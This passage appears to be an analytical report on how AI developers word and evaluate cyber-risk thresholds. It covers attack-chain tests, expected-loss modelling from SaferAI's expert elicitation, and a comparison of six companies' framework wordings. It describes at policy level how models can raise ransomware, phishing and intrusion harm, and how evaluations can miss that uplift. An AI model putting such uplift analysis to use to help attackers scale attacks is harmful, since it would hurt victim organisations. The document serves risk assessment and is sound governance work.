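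*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how large the error can be. Multiplying estimates for the separate stages of one kind of attack gives a success rate of 8.4%, but evidence from a full-chain test gives 60% for a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The paper leaves this gap as an open question. Dependence between stages might explain part of it, but the stage estimates come from a 2025 source, so they may also describe weaker models.

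Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, solved nearly all the hard single-stage challenges but none of the full attacks. Stage scores can therefore make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is. They are useful for finding where a model helps, but a developer shouldn't use them alone to conclude that the model is below a threshold.

Google added the full-attack challenges in response. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also uses two kinds of test. Capture-the-flag puzzles test how much a model helps a human attacker, and 32 simulated environments test whether it can attack on its own.

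### Attackers can go around the hard stage

An attack chain describes one route, but attackers can choose another. Suppose the criminal can skip the exploit by tricking an employee out of a password, which works 30% of the time. The attack then succeeds 15% of the time with no help from a model. If the criminal must pick one route, a model that raises the exploit's chance of success to 30% adds nothing, and one that raises it to 50% improves the attack from 15% to 25%, a much smaller gain than when the exploit was the only route. A model that writes better phishing messages and doubles the chance of getting the password raises the attack's success rate to 30% without improving the exploit.

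A model that gives attackers little extra help could cross a threshold based on exploit writing, while a model that helps them more could stay below it. A threshold based on the result of an attack, such as a break-in at a well-protected company, avoids this problem, but results are harder to test than skills.

Rodriguez and colleagues partly answer the objection by covering seven types of attack, and Google's newer challenges extend to all seven. But a fixed basket of attacks will understate the fall in attackers' costs, because attackers will switch to whatever has become cheaper. The basket of goods used to measure inflation, which Rodriguez and colleagues offer as a comparison, overstates price rises for the same reason when shoppers switch. The basket of attacks also comes from past attacks and from attempts to use earlier models, so it is likely to miss any attack that only a newer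 model makes practical.

### Running the whole chain saves more than the sum of its stages

In many criminal groups, one person breaks in, another writes the malware and a third handles the extortion. They have to find and pay each other, hand over their work and wait for replies. Google's survey could not measure the time and money spent on this coordination, because it assumed a single expert did everything. A model that handles the whole attack could remove the need for coordination even if it was no better than the specialists at any stage.

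*SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes the distinctive change as AI tools' ability to coordinate work across attack stages that previously needed closer human direction. How much this reduces human work depends on the target, the tools and the operator's skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) claims only that AI can now help attackers at several stages.

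The savings matter most because they allow more attacks. Suppose a gang succeeds in 5% of its attacks and has enough people for ten a month, so it succeeds once every two months. A model that succeeds only 2% of the time but runs 1,000 attacks a month would succeed 20 times a month. This weakens the inability argument from the worked example, because the model could be worse than the gang at every stage, including the bottleneck, and still do far more damage, at least until defenders noticed the pattern.

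A developer worried about scale therefore needs a threshold for running whole attacks cheaply and repeatedly, even at a low success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues recognise autonomous attacks as a separate risk. They propose measuring how easily a model repeats a task on other targets, which would help to detect that risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' frameworks already include a threshold for fully or mostly automated attacks. But several Forum members' thresholds specify well-defended targets, while a mass attacker can profit from attacking companies that haven't patched their software.

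## Estimating expected harm in numbers

To compare a gang that makes many weak attacks with one that makes a few good ones, a developer has to count attacks and losses as well as skill. Risk modellers do this by estimating expected loss, the average damage that one type of attack causes in a year. They multiply four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

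Expected harm is estimated once for attackers without useful AI and again for attackers who have the model. The difference is the extra harm attributed to the model.

The formula measures help for novices, speed for experts and scale in the same unit. A model that lets novices carry out attacks increases the number of attackers, and one that saves experts time lets them make more attempts. Better exploits raise the chance of success, and help against richer targets raises the damage. A threshold in dollars of expected loss could cover all of these if someone can estimate the inputs.

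### A worked example

Suppose 200 criminals each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. That makes 400 attempts, 20 successes and $100 million in losses a year. If a new model attracts another 100 criminals and raises everyone's chance of success to 8%, there are 600 attempts, 48 successes and $240 million in losses a year.

| Case | Attackers | Chance of success | Successes a year | Yearly loss |
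|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 5% | 20 | $100 million |
| More attackers only | 300 | 5% | 30 | $150 million |
| Higher success only | 200 | 8% | 32 | $160 million |
| Both | 300 | 8% | 48 | $240 million |

The higher chance of success matters slightly more, because it multiplies the loss by 1.6 while the extra attackers multiply it by 1.5. Separately, the two changes would add $60 million and $50 million, but together they add $140 million because the extra attackers also succeed more often. Comparing the logarithms of the two multipliers is a fair way to divide the increase, and attributes 54% to the higher chance of success and 46% to the extra attackers.

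A test of exploit writing might give the developer some evidence about the rise from 5% to 8%, but it would give none about whether another hundred people would take up crime.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

No standard test measures how much a model raises a criminal's chance of success. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, therefore asked experts to estimate it from benchmark results. This method, called expert elicitation, is a structured way of collecting numerical judgements where direct data are missing.

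Murray, Papadatos and colleagues began with a pilot on a single step of an attack, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). In their scenario, a gang has already tricked its way into a large American company and must now develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of succeeding without AI at 25%. The researchers then showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that task was the hardest one its AI model could reliably solve.

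The experts' estimates implied a chance of 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. If nothing else in the formula changed, expected loss would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 in the second.

Eleven of the twenty experts invited to the pilot accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded answers from two experts who had misread the question. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle and disagreed widely. The pilot showed that people can turn a benchmark score into a probability, but it did not test whether the probabilities were accurate.

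### Nine models of cybercrime and espionage

In December 2025 the SaferAI team and outside specialists extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each with a particular attacker, target and method:

- amateurs who use phishing to redirect invoice payments
- small groups that buy stolen passwords, take data and demand money
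- small groups that steal passwords and sell them to other criminals
- a criminal syndicate that floods a company's services with traffic
- ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms
- ransomware attacks on large firms
- state sabotage of a regional power company
- state sabotage of a major power company
- espionage by a leading state against a weapons maker

The researchers chose common, realistic scenarios in which they already expected AI to help, so the nine models are not a neutral sample for estimating how often AI raises risk.

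Their baseline for ransomware against smaller firms shows what goes into an estimate. They started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of the gangs attacked firms of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the remainder broke in through software flaws. That left about ten gangs. Each was assumed to make 200 attempts a year. The chance of success was 6.4%, the product of nine steps with chances between 50% and 90%, and each success cost the victim about $0.8 million. The yearly loss without AI was therefore:

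10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

Some of these inputs are close to guesses. The researchers thought the number of gangs could plausibly be from 1 to 40, and varying that number alone moves the total from about $10 million to $410 million. They settled on 200 attempts per gang per year after making three estimates: 150 from the hours ten people can work, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated. The estimate of 350 assumes that 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own figure of 6.4%, it would be nearly 550, which is above the range they considered plausible.

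One check roughly supports the baseline. If every affiliate earned as much per person as these gangs, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, compared with a reported worldwide total of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated loss, and the check doesn't test the rest, which is the victims' recovery cost.

### How the experts added AI

To estimate the effect of AI on these gangs, Murray and colleagues recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. As in the pilot, they told the experts which benchmark task was the hardest a model could solve. For each input to the formula, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Each expert had to give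 50 sets of estimates for one scenario, covering ten inputs at five levels of difficulty.

Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have cost too much, so the researchers used simulated experts instead. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

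Each input depended on one of two benchmarks. Cybench again supplied the puzzles, and BountyBench supplied real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. BountyBench is a reasonably good fit for the step of breaking into a company's public website. The researchers acknowledged that neither benchmark was a good fit for ransom negotiation, and they used Cybench partly because it includes cryptography puzzles. Neither benchmark tests phishing or other social engineering.

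Converting a score into the "hardest task" a model can solve also loses information. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers came from an OpenAI coding agent that had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. The approximation keeps the questions for the experts manageable, but they were judging a model with a different mix of skills from the real one.

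The workshop discussion helps explain why the estimates differed. A higher CTF score would not settle how many gangs there would be or how many attacks they would attempt. Some experts argued that technical skill wasn't the main barrier to entering the ransomware business. The group LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are less likely to take an unknown gang's threats seriously. Others expected newcomers to manage without an affiliation by reusing old ransomware code. The experts agreed that AI could save a lot of technical work, but they were unsure whether gangs would want to attract attention with many more attacks.

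### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying the experts' best guesses gives a single figure that hides how unsure they were. Murray and colleagues kept the uncertainty by using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a range of possible values and arrows show which quantities affect which others. The arrows start at the benchmark scores and lead to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of passing each step.

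For the steps, the network uses conditional probabilities. If *B* is the benchmark score and *sᵢ* means that the attacker passes step *i*, the chance of a successful attack is:

P(success) = P(*s₁* | *B*) × P(*s₂* | *s₁*, *B*) × … × P(*sₙ* | *sₙ₋₁*, *B*)

Each term is the chance of passing a step for an attacker who has passed the one before it. This avoids the mistake of multiplying average scores from unrelated tests, but only if the experts imagine an attacker who has got that far. The model also treats every step as either a success or a failure, so a clumsy break-in that leaves traces counts the same as a clean one.

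The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked a random value for each input from the range an expert gave, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times to produce a spread of possible losses. Each run used values from only one expert, because an expert who expects many more gangs may also expect more attempts. Mixing experts' answers within a run would let high and low guesses cancel out and make the spread too narrow.

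The simulation also handles lopsided ranges. For inputs such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution whose average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the minimum, *m* the most likely value and *b* the maximum. Suppose the 300 attackers in the invented example are only the most likely number, and the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 1,100. The long upper tail raises the average to 400 and the expected loss from $240 million to $320 million, even though the most likely number is still 300.

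The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware against smaller firms, assuming attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025.

| Input or result | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
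| Total yearly loss | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 200 |

The 1.6% is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whereas the baseline's 6.4% is a product of best guesses. The two are not comparable, so the lower figure does not mean that AI made the gangs less effective. For the same reason, the similarity between $103 million here and $102 million in the baseline is not evidence that AI had no effect.

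For a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range rises to between $30 million and $2.9 billion. Models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws since October 2025, so this case may now be the more relevant one.

### What the models found

Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of October 2025 raised expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to the AI's help with personalised emails and researching victims. The estimates were higher still for an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

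None of the four inputs dominated across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more or less than strong ones. If that is right, a threshold that covers only novices, or only experts, would miss a good part of the harm. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest driver of change, because the simulated experts predicted that gangs would hold back for fear of the police or for lack of infrastructure. This prediction is weak reassurance about scale, because it comes from a language model and concerns human gangs, so it might not apply to agents that run whole attacks with little supervision.

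The risk estimates for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms fell when attackers gained AI. The simulated experts' rationale was that the tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This cut off the upper tail and lowered the average, so some of the apparent fall in risk came from how the ranges were drawn.

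The researchers could compare the simulated experts with people only for ransomware against smaller firms. The two groups' probability estimates differed by under 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also occasionally estimated that a more capable model would have less effect than a weaker one, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

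Some of the human experts' answers were odd too. One expert put an input at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty. But eight of the nine models use only simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI, and in the one available comparison, the simulated experts gave lower estimates than the humans. If the other eight models have the same bias, the results understate the harm.

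The estimated rise was largest for phishing, which the two benchmarks hardly test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a Berkeley white paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), proposes using Bayesian networks to help set thresholds under uncertainty, with the results of cyber evaluations informing the nodes. Its case study on phishing covers realistic messages, personal targeting, automated infrastructure and attack volume. The paper also discusses countermeasures that use AI, whereas SaferAI's models leave out any response by defenders, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster.

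### Whether a threshold should be a number

Goemans and colleagues considered a numerical risk threshold for their safety case template but rejected it. Their top-level claim is instead that a model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. They thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably, and that linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field had. They acknowledged that a verbal threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation but considered it more honest.

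Murray and colleagues argue that publishing uncertain numbers is better than leaving them unstated. A developer that calls a risk acceptable has already assumed something about how many people will misuse the model and how much damage they will do. If it publishes that assumption, another expert can object that there are 40 gangs and not ten, whereas critics who see only the word "acceptable" can't tell which part of the reasoning they disagree with. Numbers also help a developer judge its safeguards. In the invented example, a safeguard that kept the success rate at 5% would cut the yearly loss from $240 million to $150 million, an estimate the developer couldn't get from a pass-or-fail capability threshold. Murray and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation also moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment over decades.

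The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. If a developer set a limit of $100 million or $1 billion a year for harm from ransomware against smaller firms, either figure would fall inside the estimated range, so the developer could not tell from the risk model whether the limit had been crossed. A limit of $20 billion would be easier to apply, since it is more than ten times the top of the range. But this scenario covers only about a dozen gangs, and a developer deciding on a release needs the total across all kinds of attack, which would take many more than nine risk models to estimate.

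Expected loss is also an awkward measure for catastrophes. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $200 billion attack has an expected loss of $200 million, less than the $240 million from ordinary extortion in the invented example. A developer whose threshold concerns severe harm would worry far more about the $200 billion attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some amount, and that experts find extreme outcomes very hard to estimate.

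A threshold could instead limit the proportional increase in loss, for example to a doubling. An error in the estimated damage per attack wouldn't change this ratio. If the damage is really $10 million rather than $5 million, both totals in the invented example double and the ratio stays at 2.4. But a ratio treats a doubling of trivial harm the same as a doubling of grave harm, and it can't be calculated for new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, for example, the baseline loss is zero.

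On this evidence, Goemans and colleagues were right not to define the threshold as a dollar figure. That choice doesn't justify keeping the calculation private, because a developer can set its threshold in words and still publish its estimates. The estimates would at least show whether its claim that a model stays below the threshold depends on assuming few attackers, frequent failed attacks, or low damage.

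### What would narrow the ranges

The chance of success has the widest range of any input in the ransomware table, and most of the missing evidence concerns failed attacks. Criminals who talk about their attacks usually mention the ones that worked, victims often keep quiet, and unnoticed attacks go unreported. Researchers need counts of the attempts that defenders stopped at each step, sorted by the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences. Security companies hold some of this data privately. Murray and colleagues suggest drawing on privileged records like those Google used for its study of attack stages.

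The numbers of gangs and attempts are just as poorly documented. Leaked records and court cases provide some evidence. For example, two convicted LockBit affiliates had each carried out at least 12 successful attacks over two or three years. Published statistics count different things. Some appear to treat every phishing email or automated scan as an attack, which is how one source arrives at 493 million ransomware attempts in a year. A shared definition of an attempt would help even without new data.

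The most direct evidence of AI's effect would come from controlled trials in which people of similar skill attempt the same attack with and without a model. Such trials are expensive, and practically impossible to run with a top state espionage team. They also measure only existing models, whereas the experts could be asked about a hypothetical stronger one. Trials could still anchor the estimates at one or two levels of capability. Benchmarks for social engineering and moving through a network would help with the steps that Cybench now represents badly. More human estimates would show whether the simulated experts' estimates are too low in every scenario.

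No single one of these would be enough, because all four inputs contributed about equally to the spread in total loss when the researchers tested them. Some of the data will also go out of date quickly. In one survey they used, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million within a year, so a damage estimate that was accurate when a developer set its threshold could be off by a factor of two at the next release.

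## Wording the threshold: novices, experts or scale

A developer that doesn't set a dollar limit has to describe the danger in words, and the wording determines which models need safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk. If a developer with the same rule wrote a threshold that covered only help for amateurs, it could release a model without that threshold's safeguards even if the model made criminal gangs twenty times as productive.

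### Six companies' wordings

The Frontier Model Forum collected six members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026, including only those on which it saw consensus. Some have changed since. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February, so the Anthropic wording in the table predates it. Google updated its framework in April but did not change its cyber threshold. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may have revised theirs by December 2026.

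OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which goes back to 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical level. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But when OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, it still cited the existing framework, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by December.

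| Developer and level | Whose ability counts | Against what | How much autonomy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | "new, high-value vulnerabilities" | Automated writing and use of exploits | Skill: "material uplift" beyond public research and tools |
| Anthropic (before February 2026) | Nobody named | No target named | The model may "enhance or automate" attacks | Type of attack: "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
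| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Nobody named | No target named, but attacks must be "high impact" | None required | Outcome: "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | The system itself | A "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | Full | Outcome: a complete break-in |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | The system itself | Popular, well-secured software | Full | Outcome and speed: exploiting critical zero-days before defenders "can find and patch them" |
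| Meta, Cyber 3 | Nobody named | Individuals or corporations | Not stated | Outcome and scale: "widespread economic damage" from fraud and scams |
| Microsoft, High | A "low-to-medium skilled actor" | Various, including critical infrastructure | None required | Skill: "meaningful uplift" |
| Microsoft, Critical (weak attacker) | A "low-skilled actor" | "major vulnerabilities" | None required | Skill: "meaningful uplift" |
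| Microsoft, Critical (strong attacker) | A "well-resourced and expert actor" | "hardened targets" | None required | New abilities: "novel and effective strategies" |
| OpenAI, High | Nobody named | "reasonably hardened targets", or any "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Automation of whole attacks, or of finding and exploiting flaws | Scale: the model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
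| OpenAI, Critical | The model with tools | "hardened" systems or targets | Full, or guided only by a high-level goal | The model's own skill: zero-days of every severity, or new attack strategies |

The Forum finds that most frameworks have converged on two dangers: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks without human help. The threshold wordings support this fairly well for automation, which Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all mention, but much less well for novices. Only Amazon and Microsoft name a human attacker, and Amazon's attacker has some training. In the seven-tier ranking by Goemans and colleagues, that person would probably fall between a technical non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice. The Forum may be basing its finding about novices on other parts of the frameworks.

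The Forum also reports that frameworks generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. It suggests this may be because such groups get less immediate value from AI tools, or because they pay more attention to international norms. The first reason was more plausible when models could solve only simple puzzles. A more capable model could save a lot of time for an expert who spends months building a malicious bundle. Google says that a model able to greatly assist attacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", and gives this as a reason to guard it against theft.

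Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it explicitly covers experts. The wordings from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't exclude experts, because they don't specify who would be using the model. But a developer that reads such a wording with novices in mind will test novices, and the wording doesn't require it to test anyone else.

### Google's move from skill to cost to harm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind works under, has gone through four versions since 2024. The first, from May 2024, had two cyber levels. A model reached the "enablement" level if it could enable "an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. It reached the "autonomy" level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations. Google observed that people with limited expertise could already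 carry out such attacks, so the autonomy level addressed the risk that a model would make them cheaper and more numerous.

In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced the "enablement" level, which referred to amateurs, with an "uplift" level based on cost. A model now reached this level if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI tools of 2024. The accompanying explanation described "fairly well-resourced threat actors" who could attack governments and critical businesses more often. The autonomy level now required a drastic fall in the cost of attacking weakly defended organisations, whether through full automation or by other means.

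Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) removed the tenfold figure and the autonomy level. It left a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it provides enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Version 3.1 (April 2026) kept this wording and recommended somewhat stronger protection against theft of the model. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, but none of them covers cyber, so no level applies to a model that would cause a moderate rise in extortion.

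Google's main threshold moved from the attacker's skill to cost and then to expected harm. Scale had its own level in the first two versions and has had none since. Each change to the main threshold made it cover more kinds of attacker but also made it harder to test. An evaluator can count how many amateurs complete an attack and estimate how many days of work an expert saves. Expected harm is much harder to measure, as SaferAI's ransomware estimates showed. Google still defines a critical capability level as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs to cause severe harm, but its current cyber threshold doesn't specify any capability.

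Version 3.0 also changed the baseline to people who have no generative AI. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 with no AI, $40,000 with the AI tools of 2024 and $8,000 with a new model. The model makes the attack five times cheaper than the 2024 tools do, which falls short of the tenfold cut in version 2.0. Compared with no AI, the attack is 12.5 times cheaper, so the newer baseline counts more of the model's help. But version 3.0 gives no figure for its threshold, so a reader can't tell whether a 12.5-fold cut is enough to meet it.

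### A model that helps everyone except novices

Suppose a new model can carry out most of an ordinary intrusion through known flaws, but it finds no zero-days and needs an expert's help when it gets stuck. Novices do no better with it than with a search engine and the AI tools of 2024, because they can't get it unstuck. Experts finish an intrusion in 6 days instead of 30. A gang that attacks many poorly defended companies in parallel pays $2,500 per attack instead of $50,000.

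On a budget of $1 million a year, the gang can now attempt 400 attacks instead of 20. If 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $5 million, yearly losses rise from $5 million to $100 million. The table applies the published wordings to this model.

| Threshold | Crossed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Google 1.0, enablement | No | Amateurs gain nothing |
| Google 1.0, autonomy | No | An expert has to help, so the attacks aren't fully automated |
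| Google 2.0, autonomy | Yes | Attacks on weakly defended companies become drastically cheaper |
| Google 2.0, uplift | Probably not | The twentyfold saving applies to ordinary attacks, and the experts' gain is only fivefold |
| Google 3.0 and 3.1 | Unclear | "Severe" has no figure, and many small attacks may not count as "high impact" |
| OpenAI, High | Probably | The cost of each attack was a bottleneck to scaling |
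| OpenAI, Critical | No | The model finds no zero-days and devises no new strategies |
| Anthropic (before February 2026) | Possibly | Faster experts may count, if their attacks are sophisticated and destructive |
| Meta, Cyber 1 to 3 | No | The model can't break into well-protected networks alone, finds no zero-days and isn't used for scams |
| Amazon | No | The model finds no new vulnerabilities |
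| Microsoft, High | Probably not | Low-skilled users gain nothing, though moderately skilled ones might |
| Microsoft, Critical | No | Low-skilled users gain nothing, and experts work faster but not in new ways |

A model that let one gang do twenty times as much damage would clearly cross only one of these thresholds, which Google withdrew in September 2025. Every other developer could conclude in good faith that the model was below its own threshold as worded, and release it.

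Whether the model reaches OpenAI's High level depends on the meaning of "including by". The threshold covers a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling, "including by" automating whole attacks against reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. If these are only examples, a twentyfold fall in cost is enough to reach High. If they are a complete list, the model probably stays below High, because its cheap attacks hit poorly defended companies and need an expert's help. OpenAI's description of the associated risk favours the first reading, since it mentions "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks".

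The speed that experts gain from a model gets even less attention. Suppose a software maker publishes a patch, and the average company takes 20 days to install it. An expert who needs 30 days to turn the patched flaw into a working attack is too late for most targets. With the model, the same expert needs only 6 days, which leaves two weeks when the average company is still exposed. A skill threshold doesn't capture this change because the expert is no more skilled than before, and the fivefold saving is below the tenfold cut that Google once required. Only Meta's Cyber 2 compares attackers' speed with defenders', and it applies only to zero-days that a system finds and exploits automatically.

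### Why precise wording is hard

Offence and defence use many of the same skills, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) points out. The paper describes Aardvark, an AI agent that scans code for flaws and proposes patches, which had already found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Under a threshold for discovering vulnerabilities, that would be a warning sign, although the software's users become safer if they install the patches in time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defenders before attackers catch up. Whether a skill causes harm therefore depends partly on who uses it first, which cannot be determined by testing the model.

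Meta's Cyber 2 threshold handles this better than most because it is defined by whether the system can exploit a flaw before defenders find and patch it. But this makes the threshold depend on the defenders, so a model could cross it without improving if software makers became slower at issuing patches.

A model can also become less dangerous because defences improve. If every company in the invented example patched its servers next month, the gang's cheap attacks would mostly stop working, though the model's test scores would be the same. The Forum warns that a capability that looks advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. Google's second version noted that defences might improve as models reached its thresholds, which left the net harm from a stolen model "relatively ambiguous".

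A threshold with a moving baseline can also miss uplift that builds up over several releases. Amazon's threshold counts only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Suppose those tools include earlier AI models, and each of three successive releases cuts the cost of an attack to a third of what it was with the previous one. If the company requires a tenfold saving, no release crosses the threshold, even though attacks end up costing 27 times less. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2024, avoids this problem but gets harder to test against every year, because the comparison group has to give up software that its members use every day.

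The Forum says that companies haven't agreed on what makes uplift "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Suppose 10 of 100 novices in a trial complete an attack unaided, and 15 of another 100 complete it with the model. That difference could easily be chance. With 100 and 150 successes in groups of 1,000, it almost certainly wouldn't be. Statistics can show that an effect is real, but someone still has to decide whether 50 more successful attackers per thousand are too many.

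"Hardened" has the same problem. Meta describes a protected network most concretely, as one that is fully patched and requires a second proof of identity at login. Two testers could build such a network and get opposite results if one lets the model try passwords unwatched for a week and the other has a security team that notices the third failed login and disconnects the machine. Most of the other wordings give less detail than Meta's two examples, and the Forum sees only limited consensus on what counts as best practice in security.

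### Two descriptions of OpenAI's High level

A company can also describe its own threshold in different ways. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI reworded its High level as it prepared for models that might reach it. The post defined High as models that could develop working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations".

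| | Framework, April 2025 | Post, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks | No mention of scaling |
| Vulnerabilities | "operationally relevant", so known flaws may count | Zero-days |
| Targets | "reasonably hardened" | "well-defended", or a company or industrial plant |
| Model's role | Automates the work | Exploits flaws, or "meaningfully" assists people |

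The post sets a higher standard for exploits, because a zero-day against a well-defended system is much harder to produce than an attack through a known flaw, but a lower one for the model's role, because a model can assist an intrusion without automating it. So neither text is stricter overall, and some models would reach High under one but not the other.

A model that automatically attacked thousands of moderately protected companies through known flaws would reach High under the framework. It might not under the post, because it would have no zero-days and its intrusions might be neither complex nor stealthy. A model that helped a state team stay hidden inside a power company's network would reach High under the post, but might not under the framework if the team still did most of the work and attacked only one target. The framework's threshold is mainly about scale, while the post's more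 readily covers help to experts.

The invented model probably reaches High under both descriptions, but for different reasons. The gang's cheaper attacks would count under the framework, while the experts' faster ones would count under the post if the intrusions were complex and stealthy. A developer that tested for only one of these effects could get different answers depending on which text it used.

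OpenAI's blog post explaining the threshold leaves out the wording about scale that the policy depends on, and outsiders are more likely to read the post than the policy. The post doesn't replace the policy, however. OpenAI presented it as a short explanation and may have chosen examples that readers would recognise as serious.

OpenAI's September 2026 explanation of Critical was closer to the framework, but it also loosened a condition. The framework's zero-day test requires a model to work "without human intervention", while the later explanation of Astra refers to work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person's help once a day would meet the later description but fail the original test.

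### Leaving room for judgement

Despite these problems, OpenAI and Google both decline to replace the adjectives with a fixed list of tests and pass marks. OpenAI's decision about whether a model has reached a level "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. Google says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The Forum takes a similar view, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and nobody yet knows which combination of results would.

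The invented model is the best argument for using judgement. The narrowest wordings, such as Amazon's requirement for new vulnerabilities, don't cover it. OpenAI's wording probably does, because "including by" allows for a way of scaling attacks that the drafters hadn't listed. A fixed list of tests would go out of date, like Google's basket of attacks. A fixed pass mark can also mislead when the test is faulty, for instance if a model fails half the tasks because they are broken.

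The case against a threshold that says only "significant" is that the people who interpret the word know what a delayed release would cost their company. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject. A board committee provides oversight. These people can raise their standard for "significant" a little with each model, and an outsider could not point to any written rule they had broken.

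I think a loosely worded threshold is defensible if the developer measures novices, experts and scale separately and publishes the results. It could report the share of novices who complete a set attack, the days an expert needs, and the number of successful attacks a gang can carry out for $1 million. For the invented model, the novices' success rate would stay the same, the expert's time would fall from 30 days to 6, and the gang's successful attacks would rise from 1 to 20. Company leaders could still argue that these changes weren't "significant", but they would have to justify discounting the increase in successful attacks.

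## Setting a safety margin below the threshold

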